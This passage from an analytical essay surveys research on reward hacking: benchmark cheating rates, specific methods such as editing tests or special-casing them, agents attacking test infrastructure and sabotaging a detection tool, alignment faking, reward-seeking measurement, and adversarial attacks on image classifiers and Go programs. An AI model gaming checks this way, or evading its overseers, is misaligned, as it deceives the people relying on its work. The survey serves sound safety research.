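Copying, by contrast, lowers the estimate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents that could see a record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. If other agents copied one of the six one-off exploits in the table 40 times, the catalogue would grow to 100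 cases with five one-offs, and the estimate would drop to 5 percent, even though nobody would have learned anything about the kinds still missing.

The answer also depends on how broadly each kind is defined. "Tampering with the scorer" covers a great many exploits, so a catalogue with categories that broad will soon seem complete, while nearly every case is new if each variation counts as its own kind.

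Capability gains cause the most trouble. A system can't use an exploit that is beyond its abilities, so a catalogue of its cheating will never include that exploit, however long it gets. Suppose the catalogue gives a 10 percent chance that the next cheat will be of a new kind. A more capable system then takes over, and 30 percent of its cheating uses methods that were out of reach before. If the rest follows the old pattern, the chance that its next cheat is of a new kind is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37 percent.

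### Measurements with a denominator

To measure how often models cheat, researchers have to run a fixed set of tasks and also count the runs without cheating. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 on how cheating varied with the prompt, and Rogero reproduces the results. The rate of reward hacking was 80 percent with the original prompt and did not change when "Please do not cheat" was added. It was 95 percent when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended, and 70 percent when the prompt said that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. METR probably tried these prompts where cheating was already common. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in more than 30 percent of its evaluation runs overall.

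*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) counts cheats without anyone having to predict what they would look like. The researchers took coding tasks with automatic tests and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. For instance, a test might require a function to return 5 where the instructions imply 4. They told the models to follow the instructions, report faulty tests and not modify them. No solution that followed the instructions could pass, so every pass was a cheat, even if the researchers had not anticipated the method.

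OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of one set of realistic software tasks, but on only 2.9 percent of simpler programming puzzles altered in the same way. Zhong and colleagues read the transcripts and found four methods. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer. Models also redefined when two values counted as equal, or counted how often a function had run so that it could return different outputs for the same input.

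The experiment also compared several defences. On a version of the puzzles with two contradictory tests, a strict prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92 percent to 1 percent. On the realistic tasks, a similar prompt change cut it only from 66 to 54 percent. Giving the model a way to stop and ask for human help cut it further, to 9 percent, though this reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less. Making the tests read-only patched only one of the four cheating methods. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, because all four methods depended on seeing them, but it also made the models worse at the original, honest tasks.

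The newest rates come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often agents built on 20 models cheated, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the seven lowest are all for OpenAI and Anthropic models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one cheat, in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

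An average like this can hide frequent cheating on a single scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8 percent. Rates from different tests aren't comparable, because ImpossibleBench gives models tasks they cannot honestly complete, while Gray Swan says its tasks are ordinary.

Few of these measurements deal directly with exploits that nobody has thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable loopholes in tasks and varies how much the prompt reveals about them, to test whether a prompt can prevent "unknown unknown" exploits that it does not anticipate. But whoever planted the loopholes knows about them, so at most they simulate exploits that a prompt's writer has overlooked and someone else knows about.

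### Old tricks and new reach

People who think most failures are foreseeable can point to how often the same tricks recur. In one case Lehman and colleagues collected, an evolved program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scorer then gave it and all the competing programs full marks. The models that edited their tests in ImpossibleBench did much the same thing.

Wang and colleagues reviewed past incidents and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes, such as failing to separate an agent from the program that grades it. They then built an automated tool that used these classes to inspect ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI agents. The tool found 219 flaws that the benchmarks' designers had missed, even though flaws of these kinds were already on record. Its exploits earned nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without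 solving any tasks.

All 219 flaws fit the eight classes, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the tool was looking for flaws of those kinds. The repairs are more encouraging. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, the researchers alternated between attacking and patching, and the share of tasks the tool could exploit fell from nearly 100 percent to under 10 percent. Two of the four had no exploitable tasks left within three rounds. Stress-testing worked on these benchmarks against that tool, though a more capable attacker might still find flaws.

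Defenders of the worst-case argument base their case on what newer systems can reach. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking exercises with strict limits on what they may attack. A configuration error made one exercise impossible to solve. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to break into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. Rogero describes a similar escalation in other tests. When developers blocked one route to the answers, agents looked for another, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

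Broadly, this is the old trick of looking for the answers instead of doing the work. But a designer who had foreseen only that much might have protected the answer file and left the network open. Foreseeing the general kind of exploit can still be enough if it leads the designer to remove whatever all exploits of that kind depend on, as hiding the tests did. AISI avoided harm in roughly this way, since it had built its systems securely without knowing which model would attack them or how. This approach offers more protection than a list of forbidden actions can, though it doesn't meet the worst-case standard.

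### Cheating and capability

Some results suggest that more capable systems cheat more. If this were always true, a developer could expect the problem to grow with each new model. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which models had to win at chess against a program they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36 percent of 123 runs, and the later o3 hacked it in 88 percent.

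Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models from before and after training that rewards successful reasoning. The later model in each pair gamed its instructions 32 to 170 percent more often, so a rate of 10 percent would become 13 to 27 percent. This is partly because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Letting a model reason for longer had only a weak effect, and every model cheated less in at least one setting.

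In some other results, more capable models cheated less. Zhong and colleagues generally found more cheating by more capable models, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Rogero cites a study by the software company Cursor in which OpenAI's GPT models were the exception, and another, SpecBench, in which more capable models cheated less overall. Rogero calls the evidence mixed, although a clear upward trend would have suited MIRI's argument. AISI found no clear trend either, though all five models it tested tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent for one of them, GPT-5.4. AISI considers its figures lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts. It suspects that the details of training matter at least as much as capability.

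Gray Swan's results support this, since some of the newest and strongest models cheat least. But a low rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. The model with Gray Swan's lowest rate is a successor to GPT-6 Astra. With its safeguards off, Astra attacked forbidden targets in simulated hacking exercises more often than earlier OpenAI models did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

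In these data, cheating does not reliably rise or fall with capability. But more capable models do seem able to do more when they cheat, and AISI points out that the consequences could get worse even if the rate stayed the same. At a rate of 0.8 percent, a company that gave its agents 10,000 ordinary tasks a day could expect about 80 cheats daily. The company can check the work and absorb the loss if each cheat spoils a piece of code. But if a single cheat could be disastrous, 0.8 percent is not much better than 62.8 percent, because the chance of at least one cheat in 1,000 independent tasks would still be more than 99.9 percent.

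## The dispute over whether trained systems search for loopholes

A model's cheating rate is weak evidence of why it cheats. The model may be looking for whatever raises its score, in which case it will probably find any loophole it can reach. Or it may have picked up a few bad habits that its training happened to reward, without tending to look for more. The worst-case argument depends on the first possibility, since its second premise is that capable systems search for whatever scores well. Some alignment researchers agree that such a system would be very dangerous but doubt that training has to produce one.

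### The agent that values candy

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, developed this doubt in several essays in 2022, one of them with Garrett Baker. He considered designs with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. Any grader makes mistakes. If the actor's only aim is a high score, it will search for them, because a plan that fools the grader can outscore every plan that doesn't.

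Turner compared two imaginary children. One cares only about how his mother would rate his behaviour, and the other cares about working hard and behaving well. At first they act alike. Then the first child gets smarter and realizes that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates time spent near the teacher a little too highly. He spends more time there and less on his work. If he became much smarter, he might discover that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard would make her rate him 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second child has no reason to look for such a trick, since scribbling doesn't get any work done.

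Turner is as pessimistic as Yudkowsky about the first child. He doesn't expect anyone to build a grader that a powerful actor can't fool, even for goals as simple as petting dogs or planting flowers. Arbital partly attributes the failure of patches to the complexity of human values, but Turner argues that if simple goals are just as hopeless, the problem comes from the design rather than the goal.

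Turner's alternative is an agent that values something the way people value candy. Someone who likes candy has no formula for its value and does not search for the plan that maximizes it. Turner imagines a few thousand small learned tendencies, each active in certain situations, such as one that makes a hungry person salivate on hearing the word "candy". If that tendency disappeared, the person would still like candy about as much. A gap in a formula is dangerous because a maximizer seeks it out, but nothing drives the candy lover towards situations in which these tendencies misfire. A thoughtful agent may even avoid them, as a man who knows he always loses his temper in a particular vacation home can decide not to go there.

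Turner concludes that an agent's values need not be robust in every situation. He accepts that any agent that compares plans will sometimes choose one because it has overrated it, but thinks the damage depends on how hard the agent searches. Suppose one plan in a million has a flaw that makes it look far better than all the others. Someone choosing among three plans has a 3 in a million chance of encountering one. A system that compares ten million plans and takes the one with the highest score has a 99.995 percent chance.

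On this view, designers need training that instils the right values rather than a flawless grader. Turner grants that a superintelligence that cared only about something like paperclips would kill everyone. To get an AI that makes diamonds, he would reward a pretrained model for collecting them. He says this plan still has open questions. The main one is whether the model would come to value diamonds or the reward.

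Turner thinks that training uses reward to change a system, and that reward need not become the system's goal. He argues that someone who never tries a drug never gets the reward that would create the craving. If learners always ended up pursuing whatever would reward them most, people would be bound to become drug addicts. One commenter replied that an AI doesn't need to find anything as unusual as a drug, because unless the reward signal is perfect, ordinary training will include cases where earning the reward differs from doing the task. The commenter also doubted that people are a good guide to how AI learns, since reward isn't the only thing that shapes a human brain.

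### Selection without an enemy

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, criticized the comparison with computer security in a 2023 reply to an interview with Yudkowsky. He argued that security engineers face people who are trying to break in, while the procedure that adjusts a network during training has no interest in harming the people who run it. In his view, an adversary appears only if training has already produced a misaligned system, and lessons from security don't carry over until then.

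This matches how Christiano divided the second premise into two assumptions. The more defensible one, that a maximizer may maximize very well, is reason enough to reject the actor and grader that Turner describes. Pope objects to the speculative one, that training may produce a hostile system.

The usual reply is that a search can be dangerous without an enemy. Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at MIRI, argued in the 2018 essay *Optimization Amplifies* that strong optimization can turn a tiny flaw into a decisive one, as in the example of the ten million plans. The 2024 essay *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* looks for the same effect in learning. It describes an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations that had few adults. Some populations became less fertile or slower to develop, but in others the insects ate more eggs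 and larvae.

The essay then applies this to AI. Designers rely on assumptions about what a system will learn, for example that a system trained only to predict the next piece of text won't learn to make long-term plans. If an assumption is false, a superintelligence may learn what they hoped it wouldn't. The designers would then be better off with a weaker learner, even though they are training the system to be a stronger one. Suppose they reward an AI for good code and penalize any security holes they find. If the AI writes a hole they can't detect, it gets the full reward, and the training strengthens its tendency to write such holes.

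A commenter doubted that it matters whether the system can discover the false assumption. A nuclear reactor or an aircraft's control system understands nothing, yet it can fail because its designers assumed something false. And an intelligent system that realized an assumption was going to fail might do nothing, or might warn people. The essay's author replied that the important assumptions are about the learner itself. This is a fair answer to the reactor example, but it doesn't address the possibility that a system would see the problem and report it.

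Both sides are partly right, because they are describing different searches. Training searches through possible systems and keeps what scores well. The resulting system may or may not search through possible actions in the same way. Wade's selection found a solution he hadn't intended, though no insect was looking for loopholes in his rule. The replies to Pope show that training can find loopholes, which supports the second premise in a weak form. The worst-case standard is hardest to avoid when the trained system itself searches, because it can then keep finding new exploits after training, using all the abilities it has gained.

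### Whom a model tries to please

A model whose goal is to write good code and a model whose goal is a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards good code. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their work. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on these beliefs.

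They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. If f is a style, such as double quotation marks, the grader gap is

gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and leadership doesn't) − (rate of f when leadership wants f and the grader doesn't).

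A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. The researchers repeated this with users in place of the leadership, and again with an invented European law. The preferences had to conflict because a model may treat one authority's wishes as evidence of another's. In a preliminary test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned only that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

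The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes applying this method to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. At each stage, the researchers made 36 altered copies of the model and gave them 14 coding tests. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew over the run, while the gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on short programming problems, but results were mixed on some longer tasks.

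Another experiment tested whether the model would break a promise, a more serious matter than its use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. In one version, the documents said that the grader wanted the task finished at all costs and the leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

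| Stage of training | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model had broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. Learning that the grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour, even though it then also believed that the leadership wanted the task finished at all costs. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

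To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tried it on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. For the one based on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, the average gap on one style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the other, based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the first model was more inclined to cheat. The result was less reassuring for a model that the researchers had trained to please users. It still slightly favored the grader on three of four tests, which the researchers attributed to weak training.

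The o3 results support the second premise against Turner's more hopeful picture. As developers rewarded a model for doing tasks, it gave more weight to the grader's wishes relative to other people's. But the results don't show that it searched for the grader's mistakes, because the documents stated what the grader wanted and the model complied. A late version also followed a hint when a user asked it for a random odd number. Stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader was rewarding even numbers, and the model answered 4. Following a visible hint takes much less searching than discovering a flaw that nobody has mentioned.

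*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* comes closer to testing discovery. Its experiments used reinforcement learning to train language models on four games with built-in weaknesses, such as a score that measured the wrong thing or a chance for the models to grade their own work. The models often learned to exploit these weaknesses without being told to. But they discovered them during training, so this is again evidence about the first kind of search.

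In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported that the method did not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. That may mean that Olmo isn't reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because they had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. They also acknowledge that their own evidence for growth comes from a single run. For now, it is safer to apply the premise to some capable systems than to capable systems in general.

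### Why reward-seeking might spread

If reward-seeking depends on the details of training, it would help to know which ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij, Shlegeris and others, proposes a way to measure the pressures involved. It treats a model's tendencies as traits that become more or less common during training, much as inherited traits do in a population.

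In reinforcement learning, a model typically makes several attempts at each task, and training strengthens whatever went into the better ones. Let π be the share of attempts that show some trait, and let g be how much more reward those attempts earn on average than the rest. In the simplest version, borrowed from population genetics, the trait spreads at the rate

dπ/dt = kπ(1 − π)g,

where k is the speed of learning. The trait spreads if g is positive and dies out if g is negative. If no attempt shows it, then π = 0 and it can't spread at all, however well it would pay. That is the position of Turner's person who never tries the drug.

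A trait can spread during training without causing the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulated system with a trait that played no part in the reward but was correlated with the quality of the system's actions. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. So even if a tendency spread during training, it may not have helped the model score.

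*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cites industry findings that most of a model's safety-relevant behaviours are already present before reinforcement learning starts, which gives developers a chance to address them before they do harm. Beam's developers measured how common various behaviours were at that point and how much the reward favoured them, and predicted how they would change. They then used filters and changes to the reward to suppress unwanted behaviours, such as needless formatting. This form of stress-testing weakens the case for treating training as an unpredictable opponent. But developers can measure only behaviours they have thought of, so the method doesn't cover unknown unknowns.

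More varied training may also make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, according to a hypothesis in *Physics of RL*. As an invented example, suppose that on each kind of task, a useful local habit starts out 100 times as common as the strategy of working out what the grader wants, and that the two earn equal rewards. Suppose also that training multiplies the weight of anything it rewards throughout by 10,000. With only one kind of task, both grow 10,000-fold, so the habit stays 100 times as common. With two kinds, training rewards each habit only half the time, so each grows 100-fold. The grader strategy is rewarded on both kinds and still grows 10,000-fold, which makes it as common as each habit. With four kinds, each habit grows only tenfold, and the grader strategy ends up ten times as common as each habit.

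The example oversimplifies by assuming that the strategy carries over perfectly from one kind of task to another and that the habits don't carry over at all. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a toy model, where enough variety in the training can make reward-seeking dominate by the end, however rare it is at the start.

If the hypothesis holds for real models, it is a problem for patching. When a model has learned a crude habit that happens to score well, developers usually add varied tasks on which the habit fails. This removes the habit but may leave more room for a general strategy of doing whatever the grader rewards, which scores well on the new tasks too. The hypothesis would also support the third premise, since training that makes a model more generally capable would make it more likely to look for loopholes.

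Such a model could also come to pursue things other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training favours because acting on them scores well, and says there is no special reason to expect it over the others. It also says that it is far from certain any of them will arise, partly because developers may be able to make good motives score nearly as well.

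### Permission to cheat

In November 2025, Anthropic published the best-known evidence that this may be possible, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues (2025) told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, through either invented documents or a prompt. They then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models, choosing tasks on which those tricks would work. One trick was to end the program early so that the tests appeared to have passed.

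The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to be aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

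The researchers had supplied the tricks, so this doesn't test whether models search for loopholes. It is relevant to how much harm a missed loophole can do. A model that learned to use a loophole in a coding test became less trustworthy at other work. Designers who had judged the loophole by its direct effects would have expected some bad code at worst, and would have badly underestimated the problem.

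One remedy was to stop the cheating. In another, inoculation prompting, the researchers left the loophole open and added a line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. Their explanation is that a model has already learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to do other bad things. On this account, training a model that cheats against its instructions pushes it towards being that sort of character in general, while giving it permission breaks the link between cheating and other bad behaviour.

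Turner and Pope would expect something like this. The model's wider behaviour depended mostly on what it learned from the exploit, and the researchers could change that with a sentence. This result also counts against the extra premise that the worst-case argument needs, that only robustness to every exploit would reduce the risk enough. Unlike a list of patches, a general permission to cheat can in principle cover exploits that the developers have never thought of, because it doesn't name particular ones.

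A 90 percent reduction may not be enough, since a tenth of the misbehaviour remains, and Højmark and colleagues note that models trained this way can still generalize badly. The permission also doesn't improve the code, so a developer who wants programs that work still has to close the loophole.

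## Image classifiers and Go programs that were defended against attack

Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to close one kind of loophole in image classifiers, adversarial examples, using both stress-testing and guarantees. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misclassify it. The change can be too small for a person to notice, yet the model may confidently call a dog an airplane.

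An attacker with a copy of the model usually finds the alteration by following the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make the right answer less likely. The attacker changes the image slightly, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this up to thousands of times while keeping the total change within some limit.

### Defences that passed their own tests

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The designers of all nine claimed high robustness even against attackers who knew how the defence worked. Seven of the defences relied on spoiling the gradient, sometimes by accident. Some put the image through a step that had no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some used so many steps that the gradient became extremely small or extremely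 large.

Hiding a model's gradient stops the standard attack but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. Several defences cleaned up the image before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues ran these models as usual, but calculated the gradient as if the cleaning step had left the image unchanged. Cleaning alters an image only slightly, so this approximate gradient was accurate enough to find adversarial examples. For randomized defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to zero for four of the defences when they were used on their own.

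Adversarial training held up best of the defenses. Developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model the right answers to them. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, a model trained this way still classified 47 percent of images correctly under attack.

Designers then began testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed for a specific defence. The share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen recent defences they tested. Most were no better than having no defence. They had chosen the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field, but they had not chosen them for being easy to break.

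Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and used only well-known tools. One of the thirteen defences worked by deliberately destroying the gradient, which Athalye and colleagues had warned against two years earlier. These failures were therefore like the timing attack on the password checker, in that the designers had missed them but a specialist could have pointed them out.

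Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and need careful tuning by hand. Five years later, *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measured whether language models could break published image defences on their own, which it described as hard but not intractable for them. If they can, both stress-testing defences and attacking them will take much less work.

### A guarantee with a radius

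A proof can rule out every attack of a certain kind, including attacks that nobody has yet worked out how to find. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave such a proof for a simple procedure that works with any classifier. The procedure makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, has the classifier label the copies, and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

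Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The answer stays the same for any alteration shorter than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the area under the standard normal curve to its left. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

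Suppose σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 99 percent of the noisy copies "dog" and 1 percent "cat". Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between dogs and cats, with the attacker moving the image straight toward it. If 99 percent of the copies fall on the dog side, the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations away, and 2.326 × 0.5 is also about 1.16. The attacker has to move the image that far before half the copies fall on the cat side.

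The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so the developer doesn't need to understand the network or anticipate the attack. In practice, the developer has to estimate the two probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than with certainty. The guarantee meets the worst-case standard against alterations shorter than R.

But these alterations are tiny. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over them moves each value by about 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Brightening the whole picture by 1 percent of the scale is a change of length 3.9, more than three times the radius. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote alone can't support a larger guarantee, because for any alteration longer than R, some classifier would give the same 99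 and 1 percent and still be fooled.

Even this much protection is expensive. The table gives their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Radius | Correct and guaranteed | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The guarantee also covers only whether the answer is stable, not whether it is right. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that changes an image by more than the certified limit, but in ways people still can't see. The altered image then gets its own certificate for the wrong label. As with the password checker, the proof is correct but doesn't cover what the attacker did.

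### Attacks left off the list

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how well a defence carries over to attacks its designers hadn't prepared for. They trained 48 models against various attacks, and set aside six attacks, including artificial fog, artificial snow and a kind of warping, to test models trained only against the usual small pixel changes. Random fog and snow did little harm, but fog or snow optimized against a model led it to make confident mistakes.

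A score of 100 means a model does as well against an attack as models trained specifically against it. The table shows what happened when the researchers trained models against attacks that could change each pixel value by a limited amount, and then raised the limit.

| Limit used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against the same kind of attack | Average score against the six unforeseen attacks |
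|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training against one attack tripled the score against the other six, so a defence can cover failures it wasn't built for. But raising the limit from 4 to 16 improved the score against the attack used in training by 17 points and lowered the score against the other six by about 5. A developer who tested only against the expected attack would have seen steady improvement while the model became more vulnerable to the others.

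The best models, which had trained against a different measure of small changes, scored about 51 against the unforeseen attacks. Combining two kinds of training took twice the computing power and added almost nothing. A simpler method, which mixed random edits into the training images, raised an ordinary model's score from 13 to 23 without making it less accurate. Kang and colleagues knew all six attacks and had invented four of them, so the attacks were unforeseen only in the sense that the models had not trained against them.

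### Knocking over the stop sign

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that most research on adversarial examples defends against an attacker who hardly exists. Under the usual rules, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real system where an attacker would need the change to be undetectable, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop or re-film the picture to get past automatic filters, and their viewers don't mind the visible changes. Spammers make their images from scratch instead of altering one they are given.

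The usual measure of a change's size works poorly even for changes people can't see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most images it counts as a large change.

The most common example in the field is an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that it is much easier to knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car has to drive safely when one is missing. That ability also gives the car some protection against altered signs, even if its designers never thought of them. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a classifier that resists invisible changes better but reads ordinary signs less accurately.

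This is a strong objection to presenting the usual defences as security, but the failures are still informative. If researchers can't make a classifier withstand small changes they have defined exactly, they have little reason to expect success against an attacker with more freedom.

### How robust the best classifiers are now

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended models from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 75 percent of images correctly under the leaderboard's attacks, up from 47 percent in 2018 under almost the same limit on how much an attack may change an image. It classifies 93.6 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary model, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models trail the best ordinary one by an average of 13 percentage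 points.

The true figure under attack may be lower than 75 percent. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that such tests give only an upper bound, since someone may discover a stronger attack. They add that networks are still "nowhere near as robust as human vision".

Salvatore and colleagues also propose an explanation. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. Real photographs of cats vary along only about 10 to 20 dimensions. They started from random noise and adjusted it until an ordinary network classified it as a cat with at least 90 percent confidence. The resulting images spread out over about 3,060 dimensions. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to nearly every picture, including pictures of dogs.

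Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had fewer of these dimensions, but even the most robust had far more than real photographs do. The evidence is a correlation supported by a simplified geometric model, so it doesn't settle the cause. If the explanation is right, a lasting defence would have to shrink the whole region containing adversarial examples, because they are too widespread to find and patch one by one.

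### Superhuman Go programs

Image classifiers make mistakes even when nobody attacks them, so more capable systems might be robust against attack. Go is a good place to test this because the best programs play far better than any human, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. During training, it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use the copy's neural network to choose its moves. With 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, it learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The program won 99.9 percent of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead.

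The researchers patched KataGo by preventing it from passing while that could still affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new attacker against the patched version, and it found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. The new attacker won 95.7 percent of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players.

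The attacker plays so badly that human amateurs beat it. It found the loophole because it was searching for one, and it didn't need to be generally more capable than its opponent. The ring trick is a better example of an unknown unknown than the broken image defences. People had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited either weakness.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One defence alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. The first two rows below come from Wang and colleagues and the others from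 Tseng and colleagues.

| Defence | Wins by an earlier attacker | Wins by an attacker trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on early passing | 0% | 95.7% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 0% | 47% |
| More training on ring positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few percent | 90% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% | 78% |

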